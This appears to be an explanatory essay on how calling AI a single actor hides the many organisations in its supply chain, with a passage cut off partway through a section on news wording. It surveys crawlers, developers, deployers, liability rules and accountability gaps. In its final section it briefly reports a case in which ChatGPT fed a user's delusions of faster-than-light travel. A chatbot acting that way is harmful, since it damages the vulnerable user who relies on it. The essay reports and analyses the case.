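# Treating AI as a single actor, and how this spreads responsibility across the AI supply chain

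## What does it mean to treat AI as one actor, and who are the actors behind it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a general name for computer systems that do work people associate with human intelligence, such as writing, translating, recognising faces or making pictures. News reports, company statements and laws often describe such systems as one actor that does things by itself, as in "The AI stole artists' work." But almost every AI product involves several separate organisations. Some copy material from the web, some assemble it into datasets, some use the datasets to train models (the programs at the core of the product), and some build the models into services or rely on them for decisions. Readers can check whether a sentence about "the AI" leaves these organisations out. Experiments on whether such wording also changes whom people blame have had mixed results so far.

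Suppose the complaint about stolen work concerns a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. Artists, or galleries and fans, had put the artists' pictures online. An organisation used software to collect images from web pages, and somebody chose which ones to keep and published the collection. A company or research group trained a model on it, another company may have adapted the model, and another offered it through a website. Finally, a user asked for a picture in a certain painter's style. "Stole" could refer to copying the images, training the model or making the lookalike picture, and a different party may have done each. "The AI" could mean the model, the website or the company that runs the website. The model could not have copied the images for its own training, because it did not exist when the organisation copied them.

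Careful writers also describe AI as the actor. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023), an article on US copyright law, analyzes the production of generative AI systems stage by stage. Yet a footnote about the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose training set came as a list of web addresses, reads: "Stable Diffusion then visits each URL to collect images for training." People collected those images with download software before Stable Diffusion existed. Readers of the article are unlikely to be confused, because it explains at length who does what, but a headline lacks that context.

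### Reification, agentive framing and anthropomorphism

Three habits of speech are at work in such sentences, and writers on AI often run them together.

Reification means treating something made of many parts, people and decisions as a single thing that acts by itself. In *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2023) asked how AI came to be seen as a thing at all when people disagree so much about it. She drew on the philosopher of science Helen Verran, who wrote of a "hardening of the categories", meaning roughly that people use a label for a mixed set of practices until they mistake the label for an object. Suchman argues that disputes about AI harden the category further, because someone who warns against AI and someone who sells it both assume that it is a single thing with powers of its own. Criticism of AI in general therefore helps to maintain that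 assumption. She accepts that the techniques exist and are spreading, but wants writers to examine particular ones, where people run them, and their politics and effects.

In a passage that the education blogger Stephen Downes quotes, Suchman also attributes the treatment of AI as a thing to a "strategic vagueness that serves the interests of its promoters". She argues that journalists, officials and the public are unsure what the word refers to and assume that somebody else knows. Her claim that the vagueness is strategic is harder to test than the rest of her argument, since a vague word can suit sellers without anyone having planned it.

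The history of the term gives her some support. According to the linguist Emily Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), John McCarthy and his co-authors coined it in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth, because they needed a name for a diverse set of problems that would appeal to a funder. The term now covers software that predicts protein shapes, plays chess, transcribes speech, recommends films and matches photographs of faces. Bender says that these are separate systems, each built for its purpose, and that giving them one name creates the illusion of a single flexible learner. Her point about the name holds up better than her point about the systems, because a single large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it) now translates, writes code and answers questions about pictures. But a law or news story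 about "AI in hiring" may still concern either such a model or a simple scoring formula, and the reader cannot tell which.

Umbrella terms like "AI" are still useful. People say "the banks" without supposing there is only one, and a legislature needs a general noun to write a general rule. These terms cause problems when they appear where a reader would look for the responsible party.

Agentive framing is wording that makes the AI the doer in a sentence ("the AI denied the claim") rather than somebody's instrument. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) explains the linguistics. The subject of a sentence with an object normally names the doer, and linguists have long argued that this position suggests will, awareness and causal power. English nonetheless lets a writer put a lifeless thing there. A writer can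 describe the same events by saying that doctors saved many lives by using a product called Scan AI, or that Scan AI saved many lives by enabling doctors to find cancers early.

Companies use the second form both to claim credit and to admit fault. Petersen and Almor collected a 2023 statement by Google's leaders that the model Gemini "can understand, explain and generate high-quality code", and an admission by OpenAI that ChatGPT sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect answers. Psychologists have also studied the form in texts on radon gas and obesity, where it doesn't imply intent. People who read that radon kills don't think the gas means to.

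Anthropomorphism, the third habit, means attributing human abilities, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, give the example of "hallucination". Critics object that the word suggests the model perceives and experiences things, when its output only presents false information as true. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in the literature review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, stress that people do the attributing, whether they are users, designers or institutions. They use a separate term, anthropomimesis, for a maker's design decision to give a product a name, a voice or the word "I".

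The three come apart once one tries them on simple sentences.

| Sentence | Reification | Agentive framing | Anthropomorphism |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI will transform hiring." | yes | yes | no |
| "Employers are adopting AI." | yes | no | no |
| "The spam filter deleted my message." | no | yes | no |
| "The clinic uses a caring chatbot." | no | no | yes |
| "The AI lied to its users." | yes | yes | yes |

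"AI will transform hiring" combines the decisions of several groups into one noun. Employers buy screening tools, vendors decide which applications the tools score highly, and managers decide whether anybody reads the ones that score badly. The sentence predicts the result as if nobody had decided anything. It does this without making AI sound human, since "drought will transform farming" has the same grammar. An editor could therefore remove every human-sounding verb from a text and still leave out the employers.

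The habits of describing AI in human-like terms and treating it as the actor usually occur together, so it is hard to measure the effect of either one alone. Hou and colleagues prepared two versions of a text on recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to buy or watch. In the first, the systems are "smart engines" that strongly influence people's choices. In the second, they are "complex sets of algorithms" that companies use to influence people's choices. The second version drops the human-like adjective and also makes companies the actor, so a reader who reacted differently to the two could be reacting to either change.

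Policy writers have begun to recommend wording that names the parties left out when AI is described as the actor. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, recommends replacing the phrase "AI verifies identity" in a statute with wording that names the contractor that runs the face-matching program, the developer that trained it, the datasets the developer used and the thresholds that apply. To write this, a drafter has to know who is in the supply chain.

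### The parties along the chain

An AI supply chain is the network of organisations that supply data, models, computing and software for an AI product and put it to use. Lee and colleagues divide the supply chain for generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, into eight stages.

| Stage | What happens | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Creation of works | People paint, write, photograph, code | Artists, authors, anyone who publishes |
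| 2. Data creation | Somebody turns a work into a digital file | The same people, publishers, websites |
| 3. Dataset collection and curation | Somebody gathers files in bulk, filters and arranges them | Crawler, dataset curator |
| 4. Pre-training | A training run turns the dataset into a base model | Model developer |
| 5. Fine-tuning | Further training on narrower data adapts the model | Model developer or a separate fine-tuner |
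| 6. Release and deployment | Somebody offers the model for download or behind an interface | Host, integrator, deployer |
| 7. Generation | A request produces an output | User, through somebody's system |
| 8. Alignment | People rate outputs, and the developer adjusts the model to fit | Model developer, its contractors, users |

The first two stages are older than generative AI. Most painters and programmers were not thinking of machine learning when they made their work, and Lee and colleagues observe that they are now part of the chain whether they want to be or not. The parties in the other stages chose to take part.

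A *crawler* is an organisation, or its program, that copies web pages in bulk. Its operators choose which sites to visit, how often, and whether to respect a site owner's request to stay away. They know the address and date of each copy. They can seldom tell from a page who owns a picture on it, or whether the person who posted it had permission, because records of where online material came from are poor. They pass on the files and addresses to other people, who may use them for purposes the operators don't know about.

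The *dataset curator* selects, filters, labels and publishes some of this material as a training dataset. The curator decides which languages to include, which images are too small or too crude, what counts as toxic speech, and which licence to publish the dataset under. How much the curator can know about the contents depends mostly on the dataset's size. MNIST, an older collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, is small enough that its makers could document the origin of every item. LAION-5B, from the non-profit organisation LAION, has billions of entries, and Lee and colleagues write that practitioners have no effective way to know fully what such datasets contain. The curator of a dataset that large knows the filtering rules well but knows very little about the individual items. Datasets often reach the next party without a record of provenance (where each item came from), and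 a licence on the collection does not guarantee that anyone licensed the works inside it.

The next actor is the *model developer*, the organisation that trains the model, which EU law calls the provider when it places the model on the market. The developer picks the dataset, the architecture (the mathematical structure of the model) and the training algorithm. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to fit the data. Staff monitor measurements during the run and may stop it to change the data or the algorithm. Saying that the model "learned from the internet" leaves out this work. Training BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, took three and a half months on 384 specialised processors, and the computing cost an estimated two to five million dollars. A developer knows which datasets it used and can test the model's outputs, but it knows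 much less about why a given input produces a given output or what individual items the datasets contained. It passes on the model as a file of parameters, and nobody can read a list of sources from that file.

The developer is also largely responsible for alignment, the last of the eight stages, though other people do much of the work. Companies such as Scale AI employ workers to label outputs as good or bad according to the developer's guidance, and the developer uses the labels to push the model toward the preferred kind of answer. The people who write the guidance and label the outputs help shape a chatbot's refusals, which a reader may well take for the chatbot's own character.

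A *fine-tuner* continues training an existing model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Lee and colleagues separate this party from the original developer because the two may differ in what they know, control and intend. A developer may train a model to avoid reproducing copyrighted pictures, and someone who downloads the model may undo that training. Their example of a model with several sources is Vicuna, a chatbot model from 2023. LMSYS Org made it by fine-tuning Meta's model Llama on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had held with OpenAI's ChatGPT and then shared. LMSYS Org released the result, and anyone could then fine-tune it again. If Vicuna gave dangerous advice, the advice might trace back to Meta's choice of data, OpenAI's training, the ChatGPT users or LMSYS Org, so attributing it to Vicuna would be accurate but would not identify who was responsible.

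An *integrator* builds software around the model without changing its parameters. It may add hidden instructions to the user's input, block certain requests, screen the answers, or connect the model to outside services. It knows its own additions thoroughly but knows the model only through documentation and tests. Integration also creates an exception to the point about copying that took place before the model existed. Some systems fetch documents or web pages when a request arrives and feed them to the model. In those cases, the running system does the copying, through a connection that an integrator set up.

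The *host* keeps the model where others can reach it, and its control depends on how it does so. A repository such as Hugging Face, which offered more than 300,000 models in September 2023, lets people download the parameters and then loses most of its control over how they are used. Meta at first gave Llama's parameters only to people who asked, but somebody soon leaked them on 4chan. Meta's later licence lists forbidden uses, which Lee and colleagues regard as impossible to enforce once the parameters are out. A company that runs the model on its own servers passes on answers but keeps the parameters, so it can filter, keep records, change the model or switch it off. It can also learn a great deal about what people use the model for.

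Lee and colleagues use "deployment" for any step that puts a model behind an interface. In EU law, a *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, in its own service or decisions. This narrower sense is more useful for tracing a particular harm. In one scenario from Hou and colleagues' survey, a small restaurant's chatbot tells a customer the wrong opening hours. The restaurant decided to have a chatbot, what to let it answer and whether to check it. It knows its opening hours and its customers, which nobody further up the chain does. It probably knows nothing about the training data, and it may not know which company's model its chatbot supplier uses. The customer sees only the restaurant's name. Scholars call the general difficulty of assigning responsibility among many parties the problem of many hands. Some also speak of an accountability horizon, the point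 in the chain beyond which a party cannot see who else is involved.

The last actor is the *user*, who gives the system its instructions. How much the user decides varies, and Lee and colleagues offer three ways to see it. The user may drive the process while the system passively responds, as a web host does. The system may do nearly everything, so that the user resembles someone who unwittingly buys a pirated book. Or the two may resemble a patron and the painter who carries out the commission. They argue that no one description fits every case. Prompts, the users' typed requests, differ in how much they leave to the system. A request for "a big dog" leaves almost everything to it, while a longer one that fixes the pose, the setting and the style of Paul Cézanne leaves it less. Either way, some randomness enters, so the same request can yield different pictures. Users know what they asked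 for but can rarely tell whether the result copies somebody's work.

The supply chain continues past the user. Users' ratings go back to the developer, their prompts may become training material, and developers increasingly train new models on the outputs of old ones. An artist who uses an image generator may have unintentionally contributed to both the first stage of one model and the third stage of the next.

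### One firm, several roles

"Chain" is a loose word, because the stages feed back into one another. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), the largest attempt to map the whole chain, treats it as a network, with each organisation as a point and each supply, investment or partnership as a line. One organisation is upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and the other is then downstream. In this report's example, the crawler is upstream of the developer, and the website that sells pictures is downstream of both.

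To build the map, they began with 36 large model developers and ran Google searches about each developer's deals and partnerships for every month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract relationships from the resulting pages. The dataset draws on more than 13,000 documents and contains about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after dropping those that appeared in fewer than three records. A hand check of 50 randomly chosen relationships found 45 correct in every field, one with the wrong status, and four whose sources they could no longer check.

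The company named on an AI product can be far removed from those that made it. The data list ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a customer for OpenAI's language models, licensed through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. IBM has its own models but rents OpenAI's when a client's application needs a larger one. Scale AI has prepared or labelled training data for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta, so one contractor's workers have helped shape rival products. One organisation can also have several roles. OpenAI is a research lab, supplies models to other firms, and deploys its own chatbot. Stability AI offers Stable Diffusion for download and also runs DreamStudio, a website that uses it. Calling such a company "the developer" names only one of its roles, and its duties and knowledge may differ from role to role.

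The map covers large developers most thoroughly, as Cen and colleagues acknowledge, because the search started from them. It relies on public and mostly English-language documents, so it misses private deals, and press releases can overstate the deals they announce. Coverage is presumably thinnest for volunteer dataset projects and small businesses that use a chatbot, where an artist or a restaurant customer is most likely to run into problems. The figure of 9,700 is therefore better read as a rough indication of scale than as a complete count.

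The parties relevant to a given product may number five or ten, and a few of them will have made most of the decisions that mattered, so responsibility for any one harm does not spread over thousands of organisations. Ties between companies are concentrated too, with the best-connected tenth of companies accounting for about 80 per cent of reported relationships, though this count ignores how much money each involves.

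### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

Even with the parties identified, "who is responsible?" can mean three things.

Anything that contributed to an outcome is causally responsible for it. The artist who posted a painting in 2015 is among the causes of the lookalike picture, since without the post there would have been nothing to copy, but nobody would blame the artist for that. Parts of a machine can also be causes. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which people judged how far an AI, its users and its developers had caused a harm. When the researchers divided the AI into a language model and an "agentic component", participants judged the agentic component to be more of a cause. People can rank parts this way without thinking that any of them did wrong, as an engineer does after a bridge collapses.

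Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. Philosophers usually require that a party knew, or should have known, what it was doing and had some control over it, so responsibility in the AI supply chain depends largely on what each party can know and decide. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, the philosopher of technology Jan Wasserziehr argues that an AI system cannot be morally responsible because it is a tool built by people with interests of their own. He adds that humanising such systems makes it easier for their creators to avoid responsibility. This second claim is a prediction about how audiences react, so it could be wrong even if he is right about machines. Freire and colleagues call a system that pursues specified goals with some operational autonomy an "agentic tool". The term lets a writer report that software took an action without implying that it bears moral responsibility.

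Legal responsibility, or liability, is what a court will enforce. A party can be liable even if it did nothing blameworthy, and not every blameworthy party is liable. In most of the world, an AI cannot be liable. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert body that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, published one on harms from AI in July 2026. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce reasoned that an AI cannot be liable for harm because it has no legal personhood. A court can therefore act on a complaint about "the AI" only if it is brought against a person or an organisation.

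Contracts often determine who pays between a supplier and its customer. The artist in the example has no contract with anyone in the chain, and the law firm Slaughter and May notes that in such cases the law of negligence often decides who pays. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the harm. Because the standard is reasonable care, the defence that a party could not have known is often strong.

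Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for a certain kind of harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Many legal systems apply a rule of this type to manufacturers of defective products, though the claimant still has to prove the defect and that it caused the harm.

Vicarious liability makes one party answer for a wrong that another committed, because of the relationship between them. The standard case is an employer's liability for wrongs its employees commit at work. The rule only applies if the wrongdoer is a legal person. A company can therefore be vicariously liable for an employee who misused a chatbot, but not for the chatbot itself if, as the taskforce assumes, AI is not a legal person.

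When several parties are liable for the same loss, the amount the victim can recover from each depends on the liability rule. Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover the whole recoverable loss from any one party, which must then seek contributions from the rest. Under proportionate liability, each party pays only for its own share of the fault. Suppose an artist proves a loss of £100,000, and a court assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the model developer, 30 per cent to the deployer and 10 per cent to the dataset curator. The developer is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the artist can collect the full £100,000 from the deployer, which may get £10,000 back from the curator but bears the developer's £60,000 share. Under proportionate liability, the artist collects £40,000 and bears the remaining £60,000.

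## Why does responsibility thin out along a chain of organisations?

The artist's £100,000 claim was easy to divide because the example stated each party's share of the fault. Real disputes seldom begin with such figures. Scholars began to explain why long before modern AI, and most of their explanations concern how organisations divide work, share information and write contracts. These explanations would hold even if nobody ever described a machine as the culprit, so they are a baseline for judging how much that description adds to the spread of responsibility.

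### Many hands and four barriers to accountability

In a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in government. He found two common answers inadequate, because blaming whoever is in charge can punish people for acts they did not know about and could not have prevented, and blaming everyone equally ignores what each of them did. He wanted to judge officials by their own contribution and knowledge. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, also credits him with proposing that organisations set up additional oversight bodies and give conflicting responsibilities to different bodies. But Thompson's officials all worked for one government, while the firms in an AI supply chain have no common superior except the courts and regulators of the countries where they operate.

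The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996, naming it as one of four barriers to accountability, along with "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which Nissenbaum wrote with Cooper, Laufer and others, examines how each barrier applies to machine learning.

Cooper and colleagues found that the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to say who is responsible for a harm, had become harder to resolve. Several teams may work on one model, and a bias in the data can grow as the work passes between them. A company may also adapt a model that many people have already worked on. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing a harm through these steps as a solvable technical problem.

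Nissenbaum used "bugs" as a name for the habit of treating software errors as natural hazards that are nobody's responsibility. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because any statistical method makes some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy. Its developers can describe any missed tumour as an expected error, even though people decided that 94 per cent was accurate enough for release.

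People make a computer a scapegoat when they trace a harm to it and look no further for a cause. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. People can do this without describing the computer in human terms. When others found racial bias in Northpointe's tool for assessing the risk posed by criminal defendants, the company replied that mathematical definitions of fairness conflict, and cited one that showed no bias. Cooper and colleagues count this as scapegoating too, because the company presented its own choice as a fact of mathematics.

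A company has ownership without liability when it combines strong property rights with contracts that disclaim responsibility. It may refuse an outside audit by calling its system a trade secret, and use its terms of service to deny liability for what the system does. Cooper and colleagues add that makers sometimes shift the blame to the user, citing accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot driving feature.

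### Small contributions to a large failure

A product that depends on many firms can fail often even when each firm is fairly careful. Suppose a product depends on five firms: a crawler, a dataset curator, a model developer, an integrator and a deployer. Each lets a serious fault through 2 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The product is sound only if all five get their part right, which happens with probability 0.98⁵, or about 90.4 per cent, so it fails in about 9.6 per cent of cases.

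Each firm can truthfully say that its own contribution is small. Roughly four out of five failures involve no fault of its own, and even if it had worked perfectly, the product would still have failed in 7.8 per cent of cases. If all five firms halved their error rates, failures would drop to 4.9 per cent, but no firm can achieve that alone.

In this example, every failure has at least one firm at fault, and complete records would show which. Real chains can be harder for the victim because the records are often incomplete, and some failures arise from a combination of parts that each work properly.

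### What a firm can see, and what its engineers regard as their job

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, explain that the accountability horizon, the point beyond which a firm can't see along its supply chain, is usually close. A firm generally knows the companies it deals with directly and perhaps the companies those deal with, but it may know nothing about anyone further away. In many chains, no party knows both how the model was built and how customers will use it, so none can properly assess the product's risks.

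The chain can also change from one request to the next. A program that detects a face in a video may send the picture to a separate company's recognition service, and a match there may activate a third system. It may become clear only afterwards which organisations were involved.

Cobbe and colleagues argue that providers also arrange these relationships to their own advantage. A small company that builds an app depends heavily on its model supplier, which has many other customers and can set its terms without negotiating. Those terms let the supplier change or withdraw the service and disclaim liability for its use. The argument rests on legal analysis and on suppliers' published terms. Cen and colleagues note that researchers have done relatively little to document who is connected to whom in these chains, so there is little evidence of how much of its own chain a typical firm can trace.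 Firms could trace more of it if, for instance, suppliers checked who their customers are, as banks do, but Cobbe and colleagues expect such measures to reveal only one or two more steps.

Lack of information is only part of the problem, because engineers who do foresee a harm often regard dealing with it as somebody else's job. Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI practitioners in companies, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. They link this attitude to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that someone working on one part can ignore how the others work inside. Modularity saves a great deal of effort, but they argue that engineers also learn from it to treat the people the software affects as outside their part.

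Their interviewees placed responsibility elsewhere at every point in the chain. One who worked far upstream compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment, which a customer then uses to make gun barrels. An engineer who had assembled a translation demo from existing components did not feel fully responsible for the software framework, since he had not written it. He did not feel responsible for biased translations either, since the client who deployed the service would have final responsibility. Much further downstream, a technical lead who made virtual-reality software for defence clients was relieved that programme managers dealt with the users.

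The translation engineer also said that his data "was taken from official available sources", as if nobody had selected it. Widder and Nafus often heard people use the passive voice to describe choices they could have made differently. They thought the speakers were describing things as they saw them, not trying to escape blame. Wording that leaves out the actor can therefore start among the engineers, before journalists write about the product.

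Widder and Nafus's 27 interviews, all but one with men, can show how this attitude works but not how common it is. In earlier interviews for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), developers who wanted to prevent harm also still passed the main responsibility to their users. Some of Widder and Nafus's interviewees were exceptions. One engineer, asked to help track the movements of garment workers, saw in the footage that people were working from six in the morning until nine at night. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client withdrew.

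Dividing the work into modules does not confine failures to one module. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) that AI supply chains lack the modularity and spare capacity that help people isolate faults in other supply chains. They describe a "nobody's fault" environment in which each participant can plausibly blame another part of the chain.

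### Answering for what one cannot see

The deployer is usually the easiest party for the public and the law to find, but it is often badly placed to explain what happened. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why a firm may not know about risks that its suppliers built into a product. The suppliers may keep what they know confidential, they may be unaware of the risk themselves, or the risk may appear only when several suppliers' components work together.

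Hiring software, for example, can cause harm through the combination of its components. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) searched three databases for research on AI in hiring and compared it with three laws, from the EU, New York City and Colorado. They describe a chain in which one vendor's program extracts information from CVs, another's ranks the applicants, and the employer sets the cut-off score. Each part may look unbiased when tested alone, but the whole may still discriminate.

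Two filters can each meet a guideline that the selection process as a whole fails. Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing American guideline, a selection process raises concern if one group's success rate is below 80 per cent of the most successful group's. If a first filter passes women at 85 per cent of the rate for men, and a second does the same with those who remain, each filter meets the guideline, but women get through both at only about 72 per cent of the men's rate.

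Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that when someone detects discrimination, no party can say which component or setting caused it, because each sees only its own part of the supply chain. The employer has the legal duty to correct it but cannot change the vendor's model, and the vendor cannot change the employer's settings. New York City's law, for instance, requires employers to obtain bias audits, but vendors may decline to take part by citing trade secrets.

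The study has no data from an actual hiring chain, so it shows how such failures could occur but not how often they do. Sharma and Molamohammadi also seem to go too far in claiming that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system even if all of them cooperated fully. They recommend audits that test the components both separately and together, which would be pointless if the claim were true. The obstacle seems to be that nobody can compel the parties to grant access.

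System prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a language model before the user types anything, are an example of confidentiality. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position is Power* that the model's developer writes one layer, the deployer can add another, and third parties sometimes add more. Each company can usually read only its own layer, and the user reads none of them.

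To test whether the placement of information affects bias, researchers gave six commercial models information about 50 demographic groups, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. The models described the groups and ranked them in 40 scenarios about allocating resources. In all six models, the descriptions were more biased when the information was in the system prompt, and the difference was greater in larger models. The rankings could also move further from the models' baseline. A deployer could therefore make a model more biased by putting a fact about its customers in the system prompt instead of the user's message. The researchers could vary only the deployer's instructions, because developers keep their own secret. They therefore could not tell how much the developers' instructions contributed to the bias, and a deployer facing a complaint would have the same difficulty.

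Suppliers also change models after customers have had them tested. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) asked models from five providers to decide whether to invest in start-ups with identical pitches, whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. The study made 248,400 requests in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. In every run, the models favoured founders from elite universities.

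Only one of the four models tested in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available a year later under the same name and by the same route. With identical prompts, its preference for elite founders had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. A joint test of nine effects found that the overall pattern of bias had changed (p = 0.005), but no single effect changed significantly under the strictest test. Facchini could not determine what, if anything, OpenAI had changed.

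The replacement for DeepSeek's model shows more clearly how an audit can mislead. The gap between elite and other founders in the share who received money rose from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the gap in the amount that funded founders received fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. Someone who relied on the old audit would have looked for the bias mainly in the amounts. The old audit was still useful because it correctly identified the bias and its direction, but its figures described a model no longer in use.

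An investment fund using these models would have changed nothing itself. The providers' stated notice periods ranged from none to six months, and OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for a model when their documentation promised six. A fund that later had to justify a decision might also lack the records to do so. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt or thresholds behind a particular result.

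### Is there sometimes nobody to blame?

In the cases so far, somebody made each mistake, even if outsiders could not find out who. In his 2004 article *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there may be nobody to fairly blame when a machine that learns causes harm. Blame usually requires knowledge and control. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine has both, and so does an operator who follows the manual. But a machine that keeps learning may act on rules that neither of them wrote or could have predicted, which leaves nobody with enough control to be fairly blamed. This gap could open even if a single firm built and used the machine, so it is separate from the problem of many hands.

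AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, have made the argument more pressing. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, distinguish the goal a person sets from the means the agent chooses. They think rules that expect people to foresee and control an agent's actions may become increasingly unworkable. They would still keep the firm that uses the agent mainly responsible, and give its suppliers duties that match their knowledge and control.

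Several philosophers deny that the responsibility gap exists or that it matters. Johannes Himmelreich argued in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that a commander can be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, because the commander decides whether to use it. Daniel Tigard pointed out in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that holding someone responsible includes demanding explanations and changes as well as assigning blame, and that people can still do these things when a machine is involved. Peter Königs (2022) asked why a gap would be a moral problem. People already accept that some accidents have no culprit, and liability rules can still compensate victims.

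Much of this disagreement is about how much a person must foresee to deserve blame. If it is enough to know that a chatbot sometimes invents facts, a company that lets one advise customers without checks can be held responsible for the risk it took. If the company must have foreseen the particular false statement, responsibility gaps will be common. But people who let a dangerous dog run loose are to blame for a bite even if they could not have predicted whom it would bite. The critics therefore seem to have the better case for chatbots and hiring tools with known kinds of error. Matthias's argument is stronger for kinds of harm that did not appear in testing, provided the developer tested with reasonable care.

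In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite problem, in which blame is plentiful but falls on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human closest to an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it, even though that person had limited control over what happened.

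One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. An indicator light showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, so the operators did not realise that it was stuck open, yet much of the blame fell on them. Another is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and pilots with little recent practice in flying the aircraft manually at that altitude had to take over. The operators made mistakes in both cases, but Elish argues that designers and managers had created the conditions for those mistakes and attracted less attention. The same could happen to a recruiter whose job is to approve a ranked list of applicants that she cannot check.

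### If every headline were perfectly worded

If every news report and company statement named the organisation behind each decision and never blamed an AI, it would be much harder to use the computer as a scapegoat, because that depends on an explanation that stops at the machine. The excuse of "bugs" would also weaken. Readers who learn that a company released a cancer test knowing it would be wrong 6 per cent of the time will ask questions they would not ask if told only that "the system made an error".

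Most of the other mechanisms would remain even if people stopped treating AI as a single actor. A headline could list all five firms in the constructed example and still leave readers unsure which one let the fault through. Contracts would disclaim as much liability as before, vendors would still withhold their algorithms, and suppliers would still retire models on their own schedule. *No One to Blame* (2026), which sets out nine conditions that prevent accountability for AI, treats shifting responsibility onto the AI as one problem among several, alongside long supply chains and causes that nobody can trace.

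The accountability horizon also limits how precise a headline can be, because a journalist cannot name a supplier that the deployer does not know about. Often the most accurate report would be that a named employer used software that treated applicants unfairly, and that nobody yet knows which component was at fault. If Matthias is right about a particular case, a report could not name the responsible party because nobody is responsible.

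Merely replacing the AI with a person as the subject of a sentence could make the moral crumple zone worse. "The driver failed to brake" doesn't treat the car as an actor, but it may still blame the wrong party. To avoid this, a writer would have to find out who designed the system and who decided that a person should take over at the last second.

Wording may still affect the other mechanisms indirectly. Widder and Nafus found that engineers worried more about harm when they expected outsiders to hold them or their employers answerable. One participant said his company had cancelled a contract with a customer whose unethical use of his team's software was widely reported, and he attributed this to the effect of public opinion on profits. A company has less to fear from reports that mention only "the AI". But this is one employee's explanation of a decision others made, and experiments are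 needed to test how much wording affects whom readers blame.

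## How often do headlines and policy texts name the AI instead of a person or company?

In 2025 the Wall Street Journal sent subscribers a notification that ChatGPT had "admitted to fueling a man's delusions" in "a stunning moment of self reflection". The man, Jacob Irwin, had come to believe during conversations with the chatbot that he had discovered a way to travel faster than light, and went to hospital several times with manic episodes. His mother then typed "please self-report what went wrong", and ChatGPT produced text that read like an apology. In *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings*, the writer Parker Molloy objected that a program generating text on request is not making an admission, and that the wording drew attention away from OpenAI. Molloy made the same complaint about an NBC headline in which the chatbot Grok apologised.

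The Journal's article did discuss OpenAI. As Molloy acknowledges, it quoted a former employee, Miles Brundage, who said the company had been trading safety off against releasing new models. The notification left the company out, and many subscribers will have read only that.

Several research teams have counted wording that names the AI instead of a person or company. Their results run from under 1 per cent to 88 per cent, mostly because they counted different things. Critics tend to assume that such wording is everywhere. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, call it "pervasive", and *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, from the American privacy group EPIC, refers to "countless examples" in headlines, but neither gives a count.

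### What the counts of news wording found

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They extracted 49,120 sentences that mention AI and used a program to label the roles in each one with terms from FrameNet, a database of typical situations and their participants. For example, a statement has a Speaker, and a belief has a Cognizer, the one who thinks. They counted a sentence as anthropomorphic if AI filled a thinking or speaking role such as these.

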